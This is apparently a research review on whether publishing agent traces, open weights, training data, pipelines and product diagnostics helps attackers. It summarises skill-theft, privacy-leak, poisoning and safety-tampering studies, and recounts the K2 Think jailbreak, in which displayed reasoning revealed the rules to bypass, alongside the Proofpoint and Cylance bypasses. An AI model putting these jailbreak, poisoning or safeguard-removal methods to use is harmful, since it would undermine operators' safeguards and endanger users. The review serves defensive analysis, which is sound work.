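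The formula for skill transfer counts the true skills as 100%, but skills evolved from traces can perform better than the true ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the six models, skills evolved from raw traces gave a step success rate of 69.0%, slightly above the 68.7% from the true skill files.

Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, found a much larger gap. An agent built on GPT-5.5 passed 80.44% of their tasks, while a weaker open-weight agent with the same skill files passed 30.64%. The files left out much of what the stronger agent did, such as how it checked results and recovered from errors. Its traces showed these steps, and Lyu and colleagues assume a commercial service would release the traces for transparency and auditing.

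Their attack uses one successful trace for each type of task, together with the weaker agent's own failures. The weaker agent's pass rate was 43.28% without the stronger agent's successful traces and 71.27% with them, which suggests that even a few raw traces can be valuable to a competitor. This result is also stronger evidence of a reusable skill than the RedAct results, because Lyu and colleagues tested the copies on new examples of each task. The defences they tried gave only partial protection.

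A copier may not need traces to recover an agent's skills. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attackers who queried commercial agents could often recover hidden skills, or their meaning, within a few attempts. Redacting traces would achieve less against a copier who does this than in the RedAct experiment, where the no-skills baseline represents a copier who doesn't.

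### Personal data in the intermediate steps

RedAct protects methods, but a trace can also expose personal information, even when the agent's final answer doesn't. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient an appointment confirmation that leaked no private data, after passing the patient's complete medical record to another agent that only had to verify the booking.

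The study ran 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business with five models, the newest from 2024. It counted a leak whenever private data appeared somewhere the task didn't require it, even if no outsider could read it. Final outputs contained leaks in 27.2% of runs, shared memory in 46.7% and messages between agents in 68.8%. At least one of the three contained a leak in 68.9%.

These figures roughly compare publishing final answers with publishing raw traces. If the traces included the agents' messages and memory, the share of runs that exposed unnecessary private data would rise from 27.2% to 68.9%. Auditors who check only final outputs would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that such auditors miss 41.7% of violations, but 41.7 is the difference between the two percentages, which are shares of all runs.

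An attacker may also be able to get private data into a trace. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, sent live agents requests designed to make them reveal private records through different outputs. Two of those outputs, the arguments an agent passes to a tool and the tool's reply, would normally appear in a trace.

With three of the five models, 27% to 31% of attempts leaked something through the arguments, and 37% to 40% through the replies. With the other two, nearly every attempt leaked something through each channel. When the researchers removed the wording that asked for private content, leaks fell to at most 2.7% for arguments and 6.7% for replies. Ordinary requests in this small test therefore seldom put private records into the tool steps. The greater danger is someone who can both send requests to an agent and read its traces. An operator can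 reduce that danger by not giving the same outsiders both kinds of access.

Searching for exact matches would miss some of these leaks. Huang and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found 12 that revealed private information without repeating any record exactly.

### Diagnosing a fault without naming the customer

Removing names can also make a trace useless to the engineer who needs it. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on the same traces. The researchers simulated three data-processing workflows with invented customers and ran them 240 times, introducing a fault in 210 of the runs. They then prepared each trace under 15 export policies, which are rules for what to leave in the shared copy.

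In one run, a user requested customer A's 64 records and the workflow returned 16 records belonging to customer B. An engineer needs to know that the records belong to the wrong customer, but not who either customer is. One redaction policy searched for patterns such as email addresses and replaced them with placeholders. The diagnostic program then couldn't determine whether the two customers were the same, so it made no repair. A notification still contained A's email address in encoded form.

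Two redaction policies hide customers' names but still show whether records belong to the requested customer. The first adds comparison facts, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". The second replaces each customer's identifiers with a pseudonym that stays the same throughout one run and changes in the next.

For each policy, a program tried to repair the fault, and the researchers reran the workflow to check the output. They also simulated an attacker who had a list of 32 possible customers and searched the trace for their identifiers, including encoded ones.

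| Export policy | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Requested customer's identifier found, of 240 | Requested customer singled out, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 163 | 225 |
| Removal of named fields | 140 | 226 | 221 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 faulty runs gave the correct output without repair. Pattern-based redaction or removing named fields made all 60 faults involving the wrong customer's data undetectable.

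The last column seems to show that redaction made identification easier. Raw traces also contained other customers' identifiers, so the attacker often found several equally good matches. Pattern-based redaction removed many of those matches and left the requested customer as the only good one. An operator who looked at only one of the two privacy columns could badly misjudge a filter.

The simulated attacker's success also depended on how it searched. A simpler search singled out the customer in 49 of the 240 traces with pattern-based redaction. A search that also allowed for differences in spacing, capitals and the way people disguise email addresses did so in 225. The surviving identifiers were in places such as data filter settings, transaction keys, ownership stamps and unlabelled tables.

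In a smaller study, a language model ran a workflow and wrote its own explanations. After named fields were removed, the explanations, tool calls and tool replies were still enough to expose the customer in 127 of 144 traces.

The rule-based program that repaired all 210 faults had an advantage with comparison facts because the researchers had designed both around the same ideas. So they independently wrote a second program and tested it on 42 other faulty runs. It succeeded on all 42 with raw traces or pseudonyms, on 39 with comparison facts, and on 28 with either pattern-based redaction or field removal. An exporter who tests only the original program would miss the three failures with comparison facts.

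Some audit questions can be answered without knowing identities. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for working out which agent wrote which part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders hardly affected the method's accuracy in most settings. But an engineer looking for mixed-up customer records needs to compare those details.

### Identifying a customer from a row count

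None of the 15 policies stopped an attacker who knew how many records each customer had. If the trace shows that the filter selected 64 records and only one customer has 64, the attacker can identify that customer without seeing a name. Matching record counts singled out the requested customer in 97 of 240 runs under every policy, including the one that kept only metadata.

Xu, Wang and colleagues then removed seven counters from the version with comparison facts. The attack stopped working, and the original program still repaired every fault. They didn't repeat the test with the independent program, so other engineers' tools may depend more on the counters.

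Pseudonyms also left some traces easy to link. When the pseudonyms stayed the same across all runs, an attacker could rank a pair of traces from the same customer and input above an unrelated pair 100% of the time in every workflow. Changing them between runs helped in two workflows, but in the third the figure was still 96%, compared with 66% for comparison facts. Other data in the traces may have connected the runs in that workflow.

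The zeros in the table apply only to the kinds of identifiers the researchers chose. They wrote the pseudonym filter for the same formats the attacker searched for, and real logs contain formats that nobody has listed. Still, the experiment measures both attack success and usefulness on the same traces, which most of the explanation studies in the previous section didn't do.

### Filtering what agents tell each other

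*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on live conversations between agents, not on published documents. Its results are still useful here because one of the filters makes personal details less precise instead of removing them.

In the main example, a personal assistant plans a trip with a travel company's agent, which tries to learn more about the user than it needs. A data abstraction filter makes the user's records less specific before the assistant sees them, so a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". A language conversion filter turns the company's messages into fixed fields, such as price and dates, and drops everything else. The table shows how often privacy attacks succeeded when GPT-5 played both agents.

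| Filters | Privacy attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 88.51% |
| Data abstraction alone | 29.33% |
| Language conversion alone | 20.67% |
| Both | 7.77% |

Data abstraction alone cut the attack success rate by about 59 percentage points, and the assistant covered slightly more of the user's requirements with it than without it (98.83% compared with 96.58%). Language conversion reduced the success rate further, but it works by removing persuasive questions. It has no equivalent for a published trace, because readers of a trace can't ask the agent for more. The drop to 7.77% is therefore a poor guide to what redacting a document would achieve.

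Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their system with a filter that either passes a detail in full or blocks it. Attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against this filter and 5.5% of the time against their two filters together. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of making data less precise, because their system also used language conversion. In the earlier test, 29.33% of attacks succeeded against data abstraction alone, which suggests a difference nearer 38 points, although that test covered more users.

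Most of the remaining privacy failures came from details that were still too precise. For example, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Vague details such as a region, an allergy and the dates of a trip can also identify someone when combined, but the filter treats each field separately. This weakness would matter more in a published trace, because readers could keep comparing the trace with other records for years.

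## Open weights, training data and pipelines compared

A developer who publishes parts of an AI system gives up much of the control that an operator keeps over an agent when sharing a redacted trace. Published weights mostly help people misuse the model, published data exposes the people described in it, and a published pipeline may help someone insert harmful text into the next training run. The evidence is strongest for weights and weakest for pipelines.

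Many developers release only the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and Alibaba with Qwen 3. Others, including the makers of OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus, publish the weights, training data and pipeline. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with open data or an open pipeline but closed weights, so researchers can't use real releases to learn how publishing data or a pipeline without the weights affects the attack surface.

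### Removing safety training from open weights

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models resist this. They applied nine kinds of tampering, mostly further training on harmful or harmless examples, and searched for the settings that made each model's answers most harmful. They rejected settings that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, because an attacker has little use for a damaged model. Without that limit, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

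The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. It depends on whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing the reply is, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of attempts succeed. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 0.64 to 0.90.

Tampering also took little data. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached a score of 0.93 after further training on 64 harmful examples. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though much less, so companies that fine-tune a model with no bad intentions can weaken its refusals by accident. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.85 after deliberate tampering and 0.35 after harmless training.

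Some developers try to build resistance into their models before release. Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with such defences. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the general test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. In another test, the researchers tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack. This worked well in some cases, reducing one Qwen model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But with either defence, every model still scored 0.82 or higher after the full-strength attack.

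The rise from 0.64 to 0.90 may overstate the marginal effect of publishing the Mistral weights, because the lower score comes from the original model answering harmful requests with no attack, and someone without the weights could still try to jailbreak it. The experiment by Tan and colleagues described earlier more closely compares attackers with and without access to the weights. Access to the target's weights raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 13% to 50%, but the attackers without access also couldn't query the target while preparing, which many real attackers can do.

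According to Zingg and colleagues, attackers who use only the ordinary interface already have high success rates in many cases. This limits how much publishing the weights can raise those rates. If 90% of attempts succeed without the weights, publication can add at most 10 percentage points. Keeping weights closed doesn't always prevent tampering, because some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models. However, a provider can check the training examples and the resulting model.

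However, success rates leave out much of what attackers gain by downloading a model. They can run it on their own computers, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply. They also have to remove the safety training only once, whereas a user of a hosted model may need a new jailbreak whenever the operator blocks the old one. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, Zingg and colleagues argue that developers should test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

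Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker can't raise a model's capabilities arbitrarily by fine-tuning it, because its original training limits them. A developer can therefore reduce the danger by removing hazardous material, such as weapons research, from the training data. The review describes this as one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences meant to make a model keep refusing harmful requests, so their results aren't evidence against filtering the data.

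Open weights also let someone alter a model and offer the altered copy under its original name on a lookalike website. Users can detect this by comparing the cryptographic hash of their download (a short fingerprint of the file) with the one the developer published, but not everyone checks.

### Membership inference with and without the weights

Weights seem to make much less difference to attacks on people in the training data. Zingg and colleagues report that membership inference is "only marginally stronger" against open-weight models than against closed ones. They cite *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019), which argues that under certain assumptions the weights add nothing to the attack.

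Their argument starts from the randomness of training. Let $m_i$ be 1 if record $z_i$ was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't, and let $\ell(w,z_i)$ be the loss, or error, of a model with weights $w$ on that record. Suppose that training produces the weights $w$ with probability

$$P(w)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(w,z_i)\right),$$

where a larger $T$ means more randomness. Including a particular record $z_1$ multiplies the right-hand side by $e^{-\ell(w,z_1)/T}$. When an attacker compares the two possibilities, that the record was in the data or that it wasn't, everything else that depends on the weights cancels:

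$$\ln\frac{P(w\mid m_1=1)}{P(w\mid m_1=0)}=-\frac{\ell(w,z_1)}{T}+c$$

The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $w$, so an attacker needs only the loss on the record, which they can calculate if the operator returns probabilities. If a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, the loss is $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the assumption about how training works. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many steps, each based on a small batch of records. Suri and colleagues show that the resulting probabilities also depend on the gradient of the loss and on its curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. An outsider can't calculate these without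 the weights. An attack based on this result outperformed the leading earlier attacks in settings the researchers describe as simple.

That attack is better suited to an auditor than to a stranger who has downloaded a model. Its formula uses the gradient and curvature of the loss over the other training records, so someone with the weights but not the data would have to estimate both. Suri and colleagues also assume that removing one record hardly changes the curvature, which they expect to hold unless the record is an outlier. The theory may therefore be least reliable for people with unusual records, who were especially exposed in some of the explanation attacks described earlier.

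For language models, attackers may not need probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests an attack that relies on word sequences shared by the model's output and the text being tested. It performed about as well as attacks with access to the model's internals, and sometimes better. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that another text-only attack works on recent proprietary models. This attack estimates probabilities by querying the model repeatedly, while an attacker with access to the probabilities needs to run the model only once per text. Having the weights therefore saves an attacker effort, and it lets them hide the attempt from the operator, even where it adds little accuracy.

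Zingg and colleagues add that membership inference is generally weak against large general-purpose models and stronger against fine-tuned ones. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its patients' chats and publishes the fine-tuned model therefore faces a greater risk from this attack than the developer of the original model.

### Personal data in open training sets

If the developer publishes the training data, anyone can find out who is in it by searching for a name, without an attack. The marginal effect is the largest possible, since an attacker goes from a weak statistical guess to a certain answer and also sees everything in the record.

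Keeping training data closed doesn't fully protect it, since researchers have extracted training text from closed models through ordinary queries. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a deliberate attempt to extract a model's training data can't recover all of it, while a published file contains everything.

Shen and colleagues also describe more limited forms of access, such as releasing a sample of the dataset or offering a lookup service that tells people whether a given document is in it. A novelist could use the lookup service to find out whether a company trained on her books. If the dataset contained patient records, however, an attacker could use the same service to determine with certainty whether a particular record was included. An operator could reduce this risk by answering only people's questions about their own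 records.

Developers can also scrub the data by removing or masking names, phone numbers and other personal details. Scrubbing before training protects both the published data and the model. Zingg and colleagues call scrubbing "lossy and imperfect" because it removes useful text and misses some personal details. They don't give a figure for how much it reduces leakage.

In the earlier pharmacy example, a program that masks names would find nothing to remove in "a 67-year-old man with a rare metabolic disease" from the Leeds branch, although his neighbours might recognise him. Deleting every age, illness and place would protect him better, but would leave little for a medical assistant to learn from. Language models make the problem worse because they can infer sensitive facts from text that most people would consider harmless.

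The timing of scrubbing also matters. If a developer trains on the raw chats and then publishes a scrubbed version, the model might still repeat the removed details. Outsiders would also be studying different data from what the developer trained on.

Other protections apply only to the model. Removing duplicates from the training data makes the model less likely to memorise a passage, but one copy remains in the published file for anyone to read. Differentially private training does not hide the records themselves. Both methods help when the data stays closed, but a developer who plans to publish the data can protect the people in it only by removing or altering their details first, or by withholding their records.

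### Gaps in safety training

Open data can also help people attack the model. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which harmful requests succeeded more often in languages that were rare in the training data, probably because the model handles these languages well enough to answer but not well enough to recognise the request as harmful. Someone with the training data can count how often each language appears in it and in the safety examples, and try the rarest first.

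Publishing counts of training data by language probably saves attackers some effort but gives them little they couldn't get otherwise. Anyone can guess that a model has seen less Zulu than English, and trying the same request in twenty languages takes minutes. The developer can use the same counts to decide where to add safety examples, which reduces the problem according to the studies in the review. The review doesn't compare attackers who have the counts with attackers who guess, so it's unclear how much the counts increase attack success.

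### Expired domains in published datasets

The best evidence about published data comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images from the original websites. Maintainers do this because storing billions of images is expensive and copying them would raise privacy and copyright problems.

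A website's owner can replace an image after a dataset's list of image links is published. If the owner lets the domain expire, anyone can buy it and decide what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and calculated how much of each an attacker could control by buying expired domains.

| Collection | Released | Images on the list | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
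|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older collections were generally more exposed, but new ones weren't safe. On the day COYO-700M came out, a buyer could already have gained control of 0.1% of it by spending less than $1,000 on domains, because the maintainers had taken nearly a year to compile the list. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

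An attacker can succeed by replacing a tiny fraction of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and training a model on the result. They left the captions unchanged because a domain's owner can't edit them. The model assigned a chosen picture to the wrong category in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. The headline price of $60 buys whichever images are cheapest, but the simulation needed images with suitable captions, so the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000.

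They also bought six expired domains from each collection, recorded who requested the images, and returned only an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To look for real attacks, they searched two collections for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only match was a domain whose new owner served advertisements, so they found no sign that anyone had used the method.

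Carlini and colleagues didn't compare attackers with and without the list of image addresses. Without it, an attacker could still put harmful images on a website and hope that a dataset's maintainers would collect them. An attacker who has the list knows exactly which domains to buy and needs no inside knowledge. But publication alone didn't create the danger, because the addresses would have been useless to an attacker if the maintainers had distributed fixed copies of the images.

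### What changed afterwards

A privacy filter would not help against this attack, since nobody can download images from a list with the addresses removed. Carlini and colleagues instead recommended adding a hash of each image to the published list, so that the downloading program can reject any file that has changed.

Six of the collections, including CC-3M and four from LAION, have since added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large collections released after the paper's first version still have no hashes. Publishing hashes isn't always enough. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them when the study began, but nearly all the popular download scripts didn't check them.

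Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard more than 60% of the images still available. Fingerprints that tolerate small edits would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match one.

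Distributing fixed copies of the images instead of a list of addresses would protect downloaders from this kind of poisoning, but it would take away some of the control people have over their own pictures. If a woman deletes a photograph from her website, it disappears from every later download made from the list, whereas a fixed copy keeps it until the maintainer removes it. A maintainer has to weigh the risk of poisoning against this loss of control.

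### Publishing the data filter

Developers filter web text before training to remove spam, hazardous material and poisoning attempts. An open pipeline includes the code for these filters. Zingg and colleagues cite three studies as an indication that attackers who know the filter can write poisoned text that gets past it.

A copy of the filter lets an attacker test each document privately before planting it, which poisoners normally can't do. Suppose an attack needs 100 documents to survive, and the filter removes 95% of what a typical attacker writes. Without a copy, he would have to plant about 2,000 documents, but with one he could plant 100 that he knows will pass, which takes less work and attracts less attention. If the filter catches everything an uninformed attacker writes, an attack that would otherwise fail could succeed with a copy.

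But the evidence is thin. The review doesn't report how often poisoned text got past the filter when attackers knew about it and when they didn't, and the answer probably varies between systems. In the poisoning experiments by Suciu and colleagues described earlier, hiding some of a model's features made a large difference for a malware detector and almost none for a photo classifier. Zingg and colleagues also note that a few poisoned documents can be enough, which helps attackers who know nothing about the filter.

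They are particularly worried about this risk because removing hazardous material from the training data still protects a model after its weights are public. A developer who publishes the weights and the filter together may therefore weaken one of the few safeguards that survive tampering. The review also reports some evidence that attackers succeed more often when they know a running system's guardrails.

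Developers can't keep their filtering entirely secret. Shen and colleagues list California's AB 2013, the EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation as laws that call for information about how developers process data, such as cleaning, filtering and removing personal details. The California law calls for high-level summaries of datasets, which leaves developers room to withhold sensitive details. A developer could write "we removed phone numbers and pages that a classifier rated as spam" without publishing the classifier or its threshold. Readers would have to trust the statement, since they can hardly check it by querying the finished model.

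### Publishing the timetable

Carlini and colleagues found a related weakness in how Wikipedia releases its articles. Twice a month, Wikipedia copies its whole English edition, and many developers train models on these copies. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism on a page when it is copied stays in the copy.

Wikipedia documents the copying procedure and publishes its progress live. The researchers could use this information to predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. They estimated that an attacker could get a harmful edit into at least 6.5% of English articles, and that 22 of the 35 other languages they studied were more exposed than English. Bans and limits on editing would make the real figure lower. The researchers made no edits, and Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

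Wikipedia could copy the articles in a random order over a full day. The procedure would stay public and only the order would be secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect about 90% of articles. The remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% they estimated an attacker could reach without this defense. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so comparing them doesn't show how much a random order would help.

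Delay is a better defence because it doesn't depend on secrecy. Wikipedia could make its copy, wait a day, and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Of the vandalism that editors eventually caught in the data Carlini and colleagues collected, they had undone 50% after five minutes and 90% after a day. Attackers would lose most of their edits even if they knew the timetable, though changes too subtle for an editor to notice would survive.

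### Catching an insider

An open pipeline can also expose an attack by someone inside the company. A dishonest employee can change a model's behaviour without adding false records, by choosing which records to train on or in what order. Reviewers can look for this in published code.

Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could go further by publishing a hash of the whole dataset, which fixes its contents, and then using a public source of random numbers to select and order the records. An insider couldn't arrange the numbers in advance, so they might have to add more poisoned records, which would be easier to find. Outsiders still couldn't confirm that the developer had trained on the selected records, and the review calls for more research on how well the method would work.

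## Reported attacks and published documentation

In attacks on three real products, researchers used the reasoning a chatbot displayed, the scores an email filter exposed, and the detailed log an antivirus program kept. Each company had an ordinary reason for making this information available to someone.

### K2 Think's displayed reasoning

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company G42 released K2 Think, a language model with 32 billion parameters, in the United Arab Emirates on 9 September 2025. In *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release*, Çıtak (2025) describes transparency as one of the model's key features, because users could read its step-by-step reasoning in plain text. Within hours of the release, Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI found a weakness in this feature.

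According to SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*, users could read the model's reasoning even when it refused a request, and the reasoning sometimes showed which rule had caused the refusal. Polyakov could then change his request to get around that rule. The next refusal exposed another rule, and he continued until the model answered a test request about hotwiring a car. Adversa calls this an oracle attack, in which each reply helps the attacker prepare the next attempt.

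In Swire's terms, the display increased what an attacker learned from each failure. Suppose three rules block a request and each refusal names one of them. The attacker needs at most four attempts. If he sees only "I can't help with that" and has to guess which three of ten likely rules apply, he has 120 combinations to consider. The difference would be much smaller if he could guess the rules from experience with other chatbots.

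It's unclear whether Polyakov needed to see the model's reasoning. SecurityWeek reports no comparison with an attacker who couldn't see it, and the developers' safety tests suggest that K2 Think was already fairly easy to jailbreak. Its safety scores on ten known kinds of jailbreak averaged 0.72 out of 1, and the lowest was 0.37. Those tests used prompts from public collections, which nobody had adapted to the displayed reasoning. Seeing the reasoning may therefore have saved Polyakov time on a model that other methods could also jailbreak.

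Polyakov told SecurityWeek that his method wouldn't necessarily work on mainstream chatbots, because most of them show a brief rationale and leave out the full reasoning and the safety rules. This kind of privacy filter would have removed the information he used while still letting someone check the steps of a maths solution. He also suggested that explainability and security may be "fundamentally incompatible", but one attack on one model isn't enough evidence to establish that.

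A filter on the website would also have a limited effect for an open model like K2 Think, because anyone who runs their own copy can read all of its reasoning. They might not see the same rules, though, if some came from the website's system prompt.

### Proofpoint's email scores

Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters a company's incoming email, added spam scores to each message's header, the technical information that travels with an email. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that customers mostly used the scores to see how the filter had rated a message. The scores were meant for customers, but some customers' mail systems returned any message sent to a nonexistent address, with the scores still in the header. Outsiders could therefore see how the filter had rated emails they had written.

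NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's public record of the flaw, states that an attacker could collect the classifier's email scores, build a copy of the classifier and use the copy to write emails that received better scores. The collected scores served as training examples for the copy, which is called a surrogate model.

Proofpoint considered the flaw minor and rated its severity 3.7 out of 10. The copied engine detected only spam, not viruses, and the score that researchers modelled was an intermediate value that didn't alone determine whether a message was blocked. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The company changed its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy could soon be out of date.

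Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but a better score from one engine indeed doesn't guarantee that an email is delivered. Neither Proofpoint nor NIST reports how much more spam got through. Without the scores, an attacker would have had to learn from whether messages arrived, which requires access to an inbox behind the filter and reveals much less per message. The attacker could perhaps still have built a copy, but more slowly.

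Proofpoint suggested two remedies. Customers could reject messages to nonexistent recipients before another system returned them, or they could stop adding the scores to headers. Proofpoint said that removing the scores wouldn't make the filter less effective. But customers who used the scores to check the filter's decisions would lose that ability, so the first remedy is better for them because it keeps the scores and restricts who sees them.

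### Cylance's verbose log

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber found a way to make it judge malware as safe.

Skylight's researchers began by reading Cylance's public talks and patent submissions, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes records of attacks on AI systems. They then switched on the product's verbose logging, a setting that records its work in detail. The log exposed how the product used reputation scores and combined several models. In its own account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight describes the log as a source of "high-resolution information" about how the product classified a file.

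Cylance had deliberately made the talks and patents public. Software companies usually provide detailed logs so that customers and engineers can find faults, but an attacker can install the product and read the same logs.

The researchers learned that the classifier relied too heavily on certain details in a harmless program. When they added material from that program to malware, the product often classified it as safe. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports that the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered samples. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, but 50% in Cylance's internal tests. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one of several anti-malware components in certain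 circumstances.

These percentages measure the effect of altering the malware, but not how much the log helped, because no second team attempted the same attack without it. Experiments by Suciu and colleagues give some reason to think the log mattered, since hiding features of an Android malware detector made their attack much less successful. But they tested a poisoning attack, which works differently, so the comparison is loose.

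BlackBerry added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Its published response doesn't mention changing the log. The CERT Coordination Center expected BlackBerry's changes to stop the specific bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for tampering. It attributed the flaw to a weakness common in machine learning, which hiding the log would not have fixed. A determined attacker could still have tested altered files one after another on their own computer.

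Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019, the day the researchers published it, and released a patch by 21 July. Coordinated disclosure would have given the company time to prepare the patch before publication. During those three days, the announcement may have helped attackers more than Cylance's talks and patents had, because attackers could learn from it that an easy bypass existed.

### Where the information came from

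MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. One of its headings is reconnaissance, which MITRE D3FEND's *Reconnaissance*, an entry in a related catalogue of defences, defines as gathering information that can support targeting. This includes details of an organisation's AI capabilities and research. PromptRiskDB counts eight techniques under the heading, and three of them are particularly relevant to published documents:

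- **Searching technical databases:** the attacker reads papers and technical documentation to learn how an organisation uses AI. MITRE D3FEND's *Search Open Technical Databases* notes that knowing the underlying architecture helps the attacker build a more realistic surrogate.
- **Searching vulnerability research:** the attacker looks for known weaknesses in the same class of model. MITRE D3FEND's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* includes existing attack code as well as academic papers.
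- **Searching the organisation's websites:** the attacker looks for technical details of products, and for the names and roles of employees.

Cylance's talks and patents fit the first category. The ATLAS record places the log under a separate heading, discovery, which covers what an attacker learns about a system after gaining access to it. Proofpoint's scores and K2 Think's reasoning are also closer to discovery, because both came from a running product.

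| Information released | Intended readers | What the researchers gained | Would the attack have worked without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think's reasoning | All users | The rule behind each refusal | Unknown, but other jailbreaks worked in the developers' tests |
| Proofpoint's scores | Customers | Examples for training a copy | Perhaps, but more slowly |
| Cylance's talks and patents | The public | Background on the design | Probably |
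| Cylance's log | People running the software | Details of how the product scored files | Perhaps, with more testing |

Every entry in the last column is a judgement, because nobody ran the comparison. In all three cases, the most useful information seems to have come from the product rather than from a document about it. Carefully redacting the system card would not have prevented any of these attacks if the company had ignored its logs, headers and displayed reasoning.

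### Selection and missing comparisons

These cases show that released information can be part of a successful attack. They can't show how often attacks succeed because of it, since researchers and journalists mostly report attacks that work. Suppose 200 attackers read a company's documents and 10 succeed, while another 200 ignore the documents and 10 also succeed. A collection of successful attacks that used the documents would contain 10 examples, even though the documents had no effect on the success rate.

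Selective reporting can also hide harm, because a criminal who reads a system card before an attack has no reason to mention it, and the victim may never find out. The lack of a well-known attack based on a system card is therefore weak evidence that system cards are safe. Researchers are much more likely to explain which documents they read, which may partly explain why all three attacks described here came from researchers.

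### Measuring the effect of cards

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of attacks on an AI system before and after its developer released a model card, system card or bill of materials. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, which each tested a single fact that such documents might contain. Knowing a product's base model raised jailbreak success by roughly 9 percentage points in one experiment, and knowing the correct names for a prompt injection added 1.9 points in another.

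A before-and-after comparison would be difficult because developers often publish the card on the day they release the model, leaving no period when the model is public but the card is not. Attacks also tend to change after a release for other reasons, such as growing interest in the product or new safeguards. A developer could publish the card a few weeks late for some products, chosen at random, and compare the logged attacks on those products with attacks on the rest. This test would still miss attackers who used the card to prepare on a surrogate and did not appear in the logs until they succeeded.

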